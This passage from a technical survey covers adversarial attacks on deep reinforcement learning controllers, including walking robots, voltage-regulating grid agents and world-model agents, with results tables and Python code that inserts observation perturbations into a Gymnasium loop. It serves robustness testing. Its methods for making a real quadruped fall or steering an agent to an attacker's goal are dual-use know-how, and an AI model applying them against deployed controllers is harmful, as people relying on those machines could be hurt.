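For continuous actions, the imitator becomes a regression model, and the gradient at the clean observation is zero again. For their other proxies, which were already regression models, Inkawhich and colleagues added a small constant $c$ to the network's output and treated the sum as the correct answer. If the output is a torque and $c$ is positive, a single FGSM step then always lowers the torque, even when raising it would do more harm, because the gradient of $(\pi(\tilde s)-\pi(s)-c)^2$ at the clean observation is $-2c\,\nabla\pi(s)$.

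Broda-Milian and colleagues avoided this in CityLearn by putting their bifurcation layer, which pushes the action towards the opposite sign, on top of the imitator. A single FGSM-style step then wiped out the discrete PPO agent's electricity savings at $\epsilon\approx0.13$. The continuous agents lost theirs at smaller budgets, $\epsilon\approx0.06$ for SAC and $\epsilon\approx0.05$ for PPO. At $\epsilon\approx0.05$, the discrete agent's electricity use rose by only 0.03, on a scale where 1 is the electricity use of a building without a controller.

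Random noise had no significant effect on the discrete agent's electricity use at any size up to 0.2. It also needed almost ten times the budget to change as many of the agent's actions as the snooping attack did. Arithmetic gives a similar ratio. If the output depends equally on all 31 features, a sign attack's changes of size $\epsilon$ add up to $31\epsilon$. Uniform random changes mostly cancel and typically sum to $\epsilon\sqrt{31/3}\approx3.2\epsilon$, about a tenth as much. Real networks don't weight their inputs equally, so the close match is partly luck.

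The snooping attack was still much weaker than an attack that used the agent's weights. At $\epsilon=0.05$, bifurcated PGD on SAC's own network raised electricity use to 1.24, whereas the snooping attack needed $\epsilon\approx0.06$ to reach 1. The white-box attack also took 100 steps and the snooping attack only one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from hiding the weights.

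Snooping did well compared with other black-box attacks. At $\epsilon=0.07$, it raised the discrete agent's electricity use about as much as Broda-Milian and colleagues' learned adversary, which had a much larger budget for most features. The learned adversary was stronger in the experiments that introduced ATLA, but the snooping attack in those experiments did not include the bifurcation layer.

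### Perturbations computed in advance

On a real machine, an attack that computes a new perturbation at every step has to finish before the agent acts. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) avoids this time limit with a universal perturbation, a single vector that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every observation.

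Adding the same vector in every state can work as an attack because a policy often responds to a feature in the same direction across many states. For the tanh policy, adding $(-\epsilon,+\epsilon)$, a constant offset like that of a badly calibrated sensor, lowers the action everywhere. An agent whose response changes direction from one state to the next would be harder to attack this way.

For continuous actions, the method uses a copy of the victim's value network $V$ and a recorded episode. At each recorded state, it checks whether the current perturbation $r$ lowers the estimated value by at least a margin $\alpha$. If not, it finds the smallest addition to $r$ that achieves this drop, adds it and clips the result to the budget. It repeats this process until $r$ passes the check on 95% of the states or the method reaches its iteration limit. The printed algorithm reverses the check, which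 is probably a misprint.

The method therefore needs the victim's weights during preparation but not during the attack. Tekgul and Marchal plan to remove this requirement by first extracting a copy of the victim, much as in the snooping attack.

The timing tests used two PPO agents and $\epsilon=0.02$. Each agent left about 7.9 milliseconds per step for an attack. The two averaged attacks in the table average the gradient over several states, then take a single sign step.

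| Attack | Preparation, Walker2d | While running, Walker2d | Preparation, Humanoid | While running, Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM at every step | none | 0.31 ms | none | 0.35 ms |
| Averaged gradient, computed during the episode | none | 20 ms | none | 20 ms |
| Averaged gradient, computed in advance | 20 ms | 0.029 ms | 20 ms | 0.024 ms |
| Universal perturbation | 8.75 s | 0.029 ms | 35.86 s | 0.024 ms |

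The 20 ms delay occurs once per episode, so an attacker loses about three steps out of 1,000. FGSM fits easily within the limit. At 0.31 ms per gradient, PGD could take about 25 gradient steps on Walker2d, which is enough for the ten-step version of MAD but not for the 50 or 100 steps of DAPGD. In simulation, the tester can pause the environment.

The perturbations were fast but ineffective at this size. Tekgul and Marchal tested budgets up to 0.2 and concluded that attacks through $V$ need about 0.2 to fool the policy effectively. FGSM was the most effective attack on Humanoid, but on Walker2d the universal perturbation did more damage than FGSM at $\epsilon \geq 0.12$.

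The attacks are probably weak because of their loss function. All four search for an observation to which the value network assigns a low value, but the policy may still respond to it with a good action. Putting the perturbed observation into the first argument of $Q$ is the same mistake. Tekgul and Marchal suggest copying the policy and maximising the change in its action distribution instead, but they didn't test this. The poor results at small budgets are therefore not good evidence that walking robots resist universal perturbations.

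### Estimating the gradient from queries

A tester who can send the victim any observation and read its action can estimate the gradient without a proxy. Chen and colleagues do this with finite differences. For feature $i$ and an attack objective $L$,

$$\hat g_i=\frac{L(s+h\,e_i)-L(s-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 in component $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ is small. PGD then uses the signs of these estimates. Each gradient takes two queries per feature, which makes 22 for the Hopper and 696 for the Humanoid.

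If $L$ is the distance from the clean action, the two terms nearly cancel at the clean observation, so the first estimate depends on small differences in curvature. For the tanh policy, these differences happen to point towards the stronger of the two attacks. But if the agent samples its actions, the noise hides them. The tester should then query the mean action or average many samples, and use a random start.

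Chen and colleagues tested the attack on agents that regulate voltage by setting the power output of generators, inverters and storage. They used PPO and A2C, another actor-critic algorithm, on grids with 6 and 39 connection points. They also attacked a model predictive controller (MPC), which plans its actions with an approximate physical model of the grid. The table gives average rewards over 200 samples with $\epsilon=0.05$.

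| Grid and controller | No attack | Random noise | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points, PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6 points, A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 6 points, MPC | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 39 points, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39 points, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| 39 points, MPC | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |

The query attack harmed both learned controllers far more than the MPC. The results varied widely between samples, with a standard deviation of 12.5 for PPO under attack on the larger grid. In a separate targeted attack on the small grid, the PPO agent charged a battery during peak demand and overloaded a line for more than 8 hours of a 24-hour test.

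Computing a perturbation took up to half a second per step. That would be about 60 times too slow for the Walker2d agent, so a query attack on a fast robot is practical only if the tester can pause the simulation or prepare the perturbation in advance.

### An opponent that only moves

If the tester also sees rewards, they can use SA-RL to learn an attack without the victim's gradients. The reward doesn't have to be the victim's. For example, the adversary in *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) learns from the distance to a goal the attacker chose.

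Many attackers cannot alter sensor data. Another driver, for example, can influence what a self-driving car sees only by moving. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied this case in *Adversarial Policies*, using two-player games between simulated MuJoCo robots. Each robot's observations include the positions of its opponent's joints. As in SA-RL, the attacker treats the fixed victim as part of the environment and trains the victim's opponent with PPO. No perturbation budget applies, because the physics of the game limits what the opponent can do.

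The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents, while the adversaries trained for 20 million. In a game where a runner tries to get past a blocker, a normal blocker won 47% of the time and the adversarial one won 86%. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's readings of the blocker's position with constant values. This "masked" runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, even though it did worse than the ordinary runner against a normal blocker. So the adversary won by changing what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. An unusual posture alone wasn't enough, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of these games.

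The attack was less effective in sumo wrestling. In matches between humanoids, a player who falls loses, and the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. It beat one victim in 88% of games but two others in only 62% and 45%, lower rates than normal opponents achieved. It did poorly against four-legged Ant robots, whose observations include 15 numbers about the opponent instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that short observations protect an agent. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later found that agents remained vulnerable to such adversaries even when their observations were short and showed the full state.

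Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversary had to use a different method, tripping the runner by lying in its way.

If the tester does have the weights, an adversary can also use the victim's internal state. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman gave the adversary the victim's action probabilities, value estimate and last hidden-layer activations as extra inputs. In a football game, adversaries given the hidden-layer activations did as well after 5 million steps as an ordinary adversary after 50 million.

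Schott and colleagues describe the method as suitable for any action space, but the football agents chose from 19 discrete actions. On MuJoCo robots, Casper and colleagues used such adversaries only to train agents to be more robust to changes in mass and friction. So it is still unclear how much the extra inputs help an attack on a continuous agent.

### Making a walking robot fall

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested neural controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their adversary receives the same observations as the controller but needs no gradients from it. It can disturb three things: the speed commands that a user sends, the robot's estimate of its own orientation, and the forces on its body. It trains with PPO on a reward of its own:

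$$r_t=-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}+c_1\,g_z+c_2(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2)+c_3\sum_j\max\!\Big(0,\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}}-1\Big)$$

The first term subtracts one point from the adversary's reward for every step the robot stays up. The other terms reward tilting ($g_z$ rises from −1 when the robot stands to 1 when it lies down), shaking (the rotation rates $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$) and joint torques $\tau_j$ beyond their limits. These terms let the adversary start learning before it has caused its first fall.

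Without further limits, such an adversary jumps between its extreme outputs from one step to the next, which real sensor errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues therefore penalised large weights in the adversary's network, which makes its output change more smoothly. In tests on the stronger of their two controllers, they also limited each disturbance's change per 0.02-second step to a tenth of its maximum.

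They began with a simple controller that walks without seeing the terrain and pushed the simulated robot with up to 100 newtons along each axis. Four standard tests, including constant pushes and maximum-force pushes in random directions, caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

People also did poorly at making the robot fall. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to try, using a joystick to push the robot and change its commands. Only three succeeded, and their attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary limited to five changes per second and without access to the joint readings needed 1.38 seconds.

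The second controller had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves. On the real robot, the attack changed only the commands (by up to 0.5 metres per second) and the orientation estimate (by up to 3°). The robot lost its balance on flat ground, as it had in simulation, and the researchers stopped the attack before the robot hit the floor. An error of 3° is realistic in size, since the robot's own estimate was off by almost that much during normal indoor walking, but ordinary errors would not be timed to cause a fall.

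Shi and colleagues then continued training this controller, with the adversary appearing in 5% of cases. New adversaries failed against the updated controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and the robot followed its commands about as accurately as before.

With the same limits on commands and orientation, an adversary also made a simulated robot fall when the robot used a model predictive controller instead of a learned one. Chen and colleagues' results for voltage control therefore don't show that model predictive controllers are safe in general.

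Newer work tries to concentrate the attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adds a learned mask to an adversary that attacks simulated ANYmal robots on flat ground and among obstacles. *Keep on Going* (2025) penalizes a humanoid robot's adversary for each step on which it attacks, so that the adversary learns to wait for critical moments. The paper argues that training under constant attack makes a robot overcautious without removing its real weaknesses.

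A stride has obvious moments of this kind, such as when few feet are on the ground. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) suggests that an attacker could predict these moments from video, and credits Shi and colleagues with showing that such weaknesses can be exploited. Shi and colleagues gave their adversary for the stronger controller information about the gait, but didn't test whether the adversary used it.

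### When a black-box attack fails

Although a successful black-box attack proves that the agent has a weakness, an attack can fail for many reasons, several of which appear in Shi and colleagues' experiments. On the stronger controller, adversaries that could disturb only the commands, only the orientation estimate or only the forces all failed, while every combination of two succeeded within the same limits. An adversary trained on the negative of the victim's reward, as in SA-RL, also failed to make a robot fall. It learned to make the robot walk badly instead, because much of the reward depended on following commands accurately.

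The safe result at 2° is also weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because Shi and colleagues looked for the smallest harmful error by scaling down an attack that worked at 3°. An adversary trained for a limit of 2° might have found a different way to make the robot fall.

Tests without an adversary support even narrower conclusions. If a robot survives 1,000 random pushes, its chance of falling under pushes of that kind is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But the learned adversary chose pushes that the random test would almost never produce, and the robot's chance of falling under those was 100%.

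When an attack fails, a tester can narrow down the reasons. If the perturbation doesn't change the imitator's action, the attack is faulty. If it changes the imitator's action but not the victim's, the imitator is a poor copy in general, or the victim responds differently to the perturbed input. The tester can also run the same attack on an agent known to be fragile. If the attack fails there too, its failure is not evidence about the agent under test. If the developer has the weights, a white-box attack at the same budget is a better check. The discrete CityLearn agent lost only about 0.03 under the snooping attack at $\epsilon=0.05$, but it lost 0.08 under bifurcated PGD on its own network.

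## Disturbing actions, forces and learned world models

A robot can fail even when its sensors are accurate. An intruder may alter a command on its way to the motor, or something may push the robot, as Shi and colleagues' adversary did to ANYmal. Tests for these cases give the agent its true observation and disturb a later part of the control loop.

If the attacker changes the action, the environment executes

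$$\tilde a_t=\operatorname{clip}(a_t+\delta_t),\qquad \|\delta_t\|\le b$$

where $\delta_t$ is the attacker's addition, $b$ is the budget, and clipping keeps the result within the machine's limits. This works for torques because 0.50 and 0.52 are both valid commands. Nothing lies between two buttons on a game controller, so an attacker there has to replace the whole action, and a budget can only limit how often that happens.

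An attacker who disturbs actions doesn't have to work through the victim's network, but the victim sees the true result and can correct it. Suppose the vehicle beside the drop in the earlier example steers back to the centre whenever it drifts. A first push of −0.4 moves it to −0.4. It then steers by +0.4, but a second push of −0.4 cancels the correction, and the vehicle stays at −0.4, short of the edge at −0.6. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, expect action attacks to be harder than observation attacks because the victim can correct in this way.

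### Spreading a budget over time

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) proposed two white-box attacks. One of them, the myopic action-space attack (MAS), has a separate budget $b$ for each step. It follows a gradient towards actions with lower expected reward, then shrinks the change to fit the budget. An ℓ1 budget tends to put the whole change into one or two motors, while an ℓ2 budget spreads it over all of them.

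The attacker doesn't know the true reward function, so MAS needs a substitute. For agents that learn action values, the substitute is $Q$. For PPO, it is the probability density of the policy, on the assumption that likely actions are good ones. With a Gaussian policy this is a poor guide. The gradient of the density $p$ for component $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial a_i}=-p(a)\,\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

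so descending it pushes each torque further from its mean, on whichever side the random draw already fell. The agent's own exploration noise therefore chooses the direction, and an agent that runs on its mean action gives no gradient at all.

The look-ahead attack (LAS) shares one budget $B$ across the next $H$ steps:

1. Run a copy of the agent in a copy of the simulator for $H$ steps.
2. Compute a perturbation at each simulated step, as in MAS.
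3. Shrink the perturbations until their lengths fit within $B$.
4. Apply the first one, subtract its length from $B$, and plan again with one step fewer.

For perturbations of lengths 3, 1 and 0.5 and $B=2$, an ℓ1 budget over time shrinks the lengths to 2, 0 and 0, while an ℓ2 budget shrinks them to about 1.87, 0.62 and 0.31. In the printed algorithm, the copy follows the victim's undisturbed actions, so LAS plans when to use its budget without predicting where its own perturbations will lead.

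Lee, Ghadai and colleagues tested PPO agents on Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker and three MuJoCo robots, with ten episodes per setting. They gave MAS a budget of $B/H$ per step so that both attacks had the same total. LAS generally lowered the reward more than MAS did. On Lunar Lander with $H=5$, only LAS had an effect at $B=3$, while at $B=5$ LAS did severe damage and MAS did some damage. Spreading the budget over time with an ℓ2 limit worked better than concentrating it, because the lander could recover between isolated pushes.

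These errors are large relative to the lander's two actions, which range from −1 to 1. With $B=5$ and $H=5$, MAS can change the action by 1 at every step, enough to switch off the main engine from full power.

LAS can also show which motor matters. It usually allocated more of its budget to the lander's main engine than to the side engines. In one episode the lander touched down, took off again and hovered until time ran out, losing reward for the fuel it burned.

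Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, report results for MAS on the same task, with a budget of 1 and a reward scale on which a good landing scores 2.5 to 3. The attack cut a PPO agent's mean reward from 2.21 to 0.74 with an ℓ1 budget and to 0.60 with an ℓ2 budget. Agents trained under the same attacks scored 2.39 (ℓ1) and 2.00 (ℓ2) when attacked, but only 2.21 and 1.74 when not attacked, because they had trained with a disturbance at every step and were not used to acting without one. The agents were tested only against the attack they had trained on, so the results don't show how they would handle other action errors.

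### Taking over or blending in

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor proposed two formulations in 2019 for agents that must tolerate wrong actions. Both have an adversary that chooses its own action $\bar a$, and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that sets its influence. In the probabilistic version, the environment executes $\bar a$ with probability $\alpha$ and the agent's action $a$ otherwise. In the noisy version, it always executes a blend:

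$$\tilde a=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a$$

If $a=0.5$, $\bar a=-1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the blend is 0.35 at every step. The probabilistic version executes −1 on about one step in ten and 0.5 on the rest. The average torque is the same, but blending resembles a weak motor and the probabilistic version resembles an occasional glitch, so a robot that withstands one might fall under the other.

The blend is also an additive error, with $\delta=\alpha(\bar a-a)$. The size of the error depends on both the agent's action and $\alpha$, and the blended action never needs clipping. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues describe the training as a game in which the agent and the adversary learn at the same time, with a critic that learns from the mixture of their behaviour.

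### Steering the agent to a chosen place

Attacks can have aims other than lowering the reward. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues trained an adversary to drive a simulated robot to a goal chosen by the attacker. The adversary adds $\delta$ to the victim's actions. It receives a reward for each step that brings the robot closer to the attacker's goal and a penalty if the robot reaches its own goal.

The victims were PPO agents in two navigation tasks, Point-Goal and the harder Car-Goal. A new pair of goals appeared each time the robot reached either one. The table gives the average number of each kind of goal reached in 1,000 steps when the two goals were at least 0.5 apart.

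| Task | What the adversary observes | Attacker's goals | Victim's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | Victim's observations and actions | 6.22 | 2.66 |
| Point-Goal | Victim's actions only | 11.12 | 0.78 |
| Car-Goal | Victim's observations and actions | 1.46 | 3.62 |
| Car-Goal | Victim's actions only | 5.46 | 4.74 |

Both adversaries also received the distance to the attacker's goal as an input. The one with fewer inputs did better, probably because its learning problem was easier. The victim's action already reveals roughly where it is trying to go, and the paper suggests that the remaining sensor readings acted as noise during training. If a learned adversary fails, a version with fewer inputs is worth trying.

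Some victims were much harder to steer than others. Across 20 Car-Goal agents, those that more often chose actions at the limits of −1 and 1 lost less control to the adversary. Clipping may be part of the reason, because it cancels any push beyond those limits. An agent that brakes and accelerates at full strength can also correct errors quickly, but this on-off control wears out real machinery.

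Adversarial training helped only when it started from an agent that could already do the task. In that case, it cut the attacker's goals per episode from 10.82 to 6.04 and raised the victim's from 0.96 to 5.72. Without an attack, the retrained agents reached 9.44 goals instead of 11.5.

### A second agent that applies forces

Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017, in which an adversary applies forces to the robot. Applying a force to a foot or the torso can test how the agent responds to movements that no change to the motor commands, $a+\delta$, would produce.

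The next state now depends on both players' actions, and the agent's gain is the adversary's loss:

$$\max_{\pi_p}\;\min_{\pi_a}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a^p_t,a^a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_p$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_a$ the adversary's. Training alternates between the two, as in ATLA. The results are often unstable because each player's environment changes whenever the other learns.

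Two recent papers by largely the same researchers propose ways to stabilise this process. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces SAC's two critics with a larger ensemble for each player. It adds a bonus for disagreement among the critics to their average estimate, $Q=\mu_Q+\beta\sigma_Q$, and reduces $\beta$ from 1 to nearly 0 during training. The agent therefore explores uncertain actions early and becomes more cautious later.

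*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) introduces RACER, which instead restrains the adversary by penalizing it when the robot is already in danger, for example when its torso is low. The adversary therefore learns to avoid pushing a robot that is about to fall anyway. A second term keeps SAC's two critics from diverging widely.

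### Testing with a new adversary

An agent that withstands the adversary it trained with may have adapted only to that adversary. Both papers therefore freeze the trained agent and train a new adversary against it. SA-RL does the same with false observations instead of forces.

The forces act on the pole in Cartpole, the feet in Walker, and the feet and torso in Cheetah and Hopper. Their limit is 1.0 for the three robots and 0.005 for the pole. The table gives the average return over five training runs. QARL, which UACER and RACER both build on, starts with an adversary that acts partly at random and makes it more rational during training.

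| Task | RARL | QARL | UACER | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 | 254 | 342 | 300 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 | 293 | 313 | 310 |
| Hopper-Hop | 14 | 9 | 97 | – |
| Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | 107 | 111 | 335 | – |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 | 145 | – | 190 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498 | 498 | – | 499 |

UACER's gain on Hopper-Hop is far larger than the spread between runs. On the Cartpole swing-up, its lead of about 223 over QARL is only slightly larger than QARL's spread of 189, although UACER's results varied by 7. The evidence for RACER is weaker. Its result on Hopper-Stand varies by 191 around a mean of 190. On Cartpole-Balance, three methods come within three points of the maximum of 500, so the adversary was too weak to separate them.

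The RACER paper also reuses UACER's baseline figures for Walker-Run and Cheetah-Run but leaves out UACER, which scored higher on both. One paper labels the baselines' spreads as standard errors and the other as standard deviations. With five runs, these differ by a factor of 2.2, which affects whether the smaller gains are meaningful.

A more serious gap is that neither paper attacks an ordinary SAC agent. Both explain the omission by saying that SAC has no adversary, but the test requires only a frozen agent, and a trained SAC agent can be frozen. RACER's table lists SAC, but only with scores from undisturbed episodes. Without SAC's scores under attack, the results rank robust training methods against each other but don't show how much any of them gains over ordinary training.

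### Attacks aimed at a learned world model

Some agents learn a model of how their environment behaves and use it to train on imagined episodes. Dreamer agents, the best-known family, keep a latent state, which is a compact summary of the situation. At each step the agent predicts this state from its memory and its last action, then corrects the prediction with a new camera image. The actor and the critic both take the corrected state as input.

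In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four such agents on 20 simulated tasks, ten from MetaWorld (robot-arm tasks such as pressing buttons and opening windows) and ten from the DeepMind Control Suite. The attacker can change only the camera image, so this is still an observation attack, but each of the five attack objectives targets a different part of the agent. They ran each objective with one step of FGSM and with ten steps of PGD.

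The score is the area under the curve of performance $R$ against the perturbation budget:

$$\text{nAUC}=\frac{1}{C\,\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}}R(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

$C$ is 1 for MetaWorld, where $R$ is a success rate, and 1,000 for the Control Suite. A lower score means a stronger attack. Because $C$ is the same for every agent, an agent that performs poorly without an attack also gets a low score.

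The table shows how often each objective was the most damaging across the 80 agent-task pairs. It also gives the scores of R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents.

| Objective | Most damaging (of 80) | R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | R2-Dreamer, Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the critic's value estimate | 32 | 0.497 | 0.350 |
| Make the policy more random | 28 | 0.468 | 0.381 |
| Change the action distribution | 12 | 0.587 | 0.351 |
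| Move the latent state | 4 | 0.597 | 0.391 |
| Make prediction and correction disagree | 4 | 0.651 | 0.421 |
| Random noise | – | 0.873 | 0.819 |

The value estimate was the weakest component by number of wins, but the scores were much closer. On the Control Suite, attacking R2-Dreamer's value estimate was about as damaging as attacking its action distribution.

It's also doubtful that the critic itself fails. A Dreamer actor doesn't use the critic when it chooses an action, so a false value estimate can't directly cause a bad movement. More likely, an image that lowers the critic's value estimate also shifts the latent state that the actor receives. If so, the result identifies a useful direction for an attack but provides little evidence about which component to repair.

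The optimiser may also have influenced the ranking. Two of the objectives, changing the action distribution and moving the latent state, measure a distance from the agent's output on the clean image. The printed algorithm starts from that image, where such a distance has no useful gradient. Random sampling of the latent state may be enough to start the attack, but starting from a randomly perturbed image would make the comparison fairer.

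In a separate test on four Control Suite tasks, the value attack lowered R2-Dreamer's score to 0.442 when it altered every image, 0.678 when it altered every second image and 0.890 when it altered every fourth. Regular clean images evidently let the agent correct its latent state.

Attacking the first half of an episode did more damage than attacking the second half (0.678 against 0.737). Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this to errors that persist in the agent's memory. But a robot that falls early loses more reward than one that falls late, with or without memory, and the benchmark includes no agent without memory for comparison.

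### Whether robustness carries over

The evidence is mixed on whether an agent that withstands one kind of disturbance also withstands others. This matters because a tester can rarely try every kind.

*A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) compared agents from five training algorithms on five MuJoCo robots. SAC was among the two most robust to simple noise in observations and actions, but its performance dropped sharply under the MAS attack, even with a small budget. The attack itself may explain part of the drop, since it uses action probabilities for some agents and a value function for others.

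The same study found that observation noise did more harm than action noise at small budgets. Once the noise exceeded about 50% of the signal's size, the damage from observation noise levelled off, while action noise kept lowering the reward. Which type of noise does more harm therefore depends on the budget.

The properties that protect an agent can also differ between observation and action attacks. Russo and Proutiere found that smooth policies, whose actions change little when the observation changes, resist observation attacks better. The Car-Goal agents that resisted action attacks instead had abrupt policies that behaved more like on-off switches.

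Robustness to forces doesn't guarantee robustness to changes in the robot either. In the RACER paper, QARL kept a return of 498 on Cartpole-Balance against the new adversary, but averaged only 295 with no adversary and varied physical properties such as mass and friction. The tiny force limit probably explains much of this difference.

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) uses an adversary inside a learned world model to make an agent more robust. Before each action, the agent simulates several possible plans. PGD shifts every predicted state, within a small ℓ2 limit, to one with a lower estimated value, and the agent picks the plan that performs best under these shifts. The networks need no further training.

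Planning with the adversary's shifts made a simulated Hopper more robust to changes in torso mass and friction, and a robot arm more robust to changes in damping and gear ratio, although the adversary had never altered these properties. On the Hopper, planning without the shifts often brought no benefit, so the adversary was responsible for the gain. Performance was stable when the limit on the shifts was between 0.045 and 0.075 but fell at 0.12. The method also has to stop simulating when its learned models disagree. Without that safeguard, the arm performed worse than with no planning.

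## How software connects attack, agent and environment

A robustness test usually combines a simulator, the library that trained the agent and a library of attacks, all from different developers. The tester has to write the code that passes observations and actions between them. A mistake in this code can make the agent look more or less robust than it is, without producing an error message.

### One step of a test

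Most simulators for reinforcement learning follow the interface of Gymnasium, a Python library from the Farama Foundation. An environment's two main methods are `reset`, which starts an episode and returns the first observation, and `step`, which takes an action, advances the simulation and returns the next observation, the reward, two flags and a dictionary of extra information. The flag `terminated` means that the episode reached an end state, for example because the Hopper fell, and `truncated` means that it reached the time limit.

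An attacked episode then looks like this:

```python
obs, info = env.reset(seed=seed)
total, done = 0.0, False
while not done:
    adv_obs = attack.perturb(obs.copy())
    action, _ = victim.predict(adv_obs, deterministic=True)
    obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    total += reward
    done = terminated or truncated
```

The environment computes the next state from the action and its own stored state, and never receives `adv_obs`. This matches the SA-MDP's definition of an observation attack. The call to `step` also replaces `obs` with a new clean observation, so perturbations don't build up from one step to the next.

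The code calls `copy()` because some simulators return the same array in which they store their state, and an attack that changed that array would move the robot as well as falsify its readings. In Gymnasium, `step` returns five values, including separate `terminated` and `truncated` flags. Code written for its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, fails because it expects a single `done` flag. A loop that checks only `terminated` runs past the time limit and adds up too much reward.

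### In a wrapper or in the loop

The tester can also put the attack in a wrapper around the environment:

```python
class ObservationAttack(gymnasium.ObservationWrapper):
    def __init__(self, env, attack):
        super().__init__(env)
        self.attack = attack

    def observation(self, obs):
        return self.attack.perturb(obs.copy())
```

Gymnasium calls `observation` after every `reset` and `step`, so the agent receives only altered observations. The wrapped environment has the same methods as the original, so the agent library's training and evaluation functions work on it without changes. This makes wrappers convenient for adversarial training.

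Wrappers are less convenient for white-box tests. The wrapper needs the victim's network to compute gradients, so the tester has to load the agent before building the environment. If the library runs several environments in parallel processes, each process needs its own copy of the network and attacks one observation at a time, whereas a loop can attack a whole batch at once. A wrapper also hides the clean observation unless it adds it to the `info` dictionary, and the tester needs that observation to measure how far the action moved.

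*ADARO-RL*, a 2026 library from IRT SystemX, provides wrappers from two perspectives, the agent's and the adversary's. An adversary's wrapper implements the SA-RL attacker's decision problem. Its `step` method takes a perturbation, adds it to the observation, gets the victim's action, advances the simulator and returns the negated reward.

The library *attacks-on-drl* uses the loop instead. Its `AttackRunner` takes an environment, an attacker and a victim. A new attack needs only one method, which receives an observation and returns the altered observation and a flag showing whether it attacked at this step. The flag is useful because four of the five included attacks mainly decide when to perturb. The example victim is a DQN agent, which chooses among discrete actions, so users with a continuous agent first need to check that the attack's loss makes sense for continuous actions such as torques.

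The same caution applies to the examples in ADARO-RL. The library has separate gradient attacks for discrete actions (`FGM_D`) and continuous ones (`FGM_C`), as well as attacks on critics. But the sample command from IRT SystemX runs `FGM_D` on HalfCheetah, which has continuous actions. The Python version presented as equivalent also uses a budget of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

### Taking the policy out of the agent library

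Stable-Baselines3 (SB3) is a widely used PyTorch library that implements PPO, SAC, DDPG and other algorithms. Its agents have a `predict` method that takes an observation and returns an action, both as ordinary arrays. This is all an evaluation loop needs, but `predict` switches off gradient tracking, so a gradient attack has to call the network directly.

For SAC, the network is the actor. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.sac.policies* shows that it uses a squashed Gaussian and keeps the logarithm of $\sigma$ between −20 and 2. The tester can put the actor in a small PyTorch module that always returns the mean action:

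```python
class MeanAction(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, actor):
        super().__init__()
        self.actor = actor

    def forward(self, obs):
        return self.actor(obs, deterministic=True)

model = MeanAction(agent.policy.actor)
```

An attack library can now treat `model` as an ordinary supervised model, with the observation as the image and the clean action as the correct label. The module returns $\tanh(\mu)$, which lies between −1 and 1, while `predict` also rescales the result to the machine's limits. If these limits differ between action components, the tester has to choose the units for measuring the change in the action.

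PPO needs different code because its network outputs an unsquashed mean, which can lie outside the limits. SB3 clips the action in `predict`. If an attack moves the mean from 1.5 to 2.5 on a motor with a limit of 1, the squared error on the mean is 1, but the motor receives 1 both times. Computing the loss after clipping isn't a good solution either, because the gradient is zero beyond the limit. It is better to attack the unclipped mean and record the change in the clipped action.

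### What general attack libraries accept

Broda-Milian found no public library of attacks on reinforcement learning agents, and so connected the CityLearn battery controller to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a large collection of attacks for supervised models. This took little extra code because SB3 gives access to an agent's networks.

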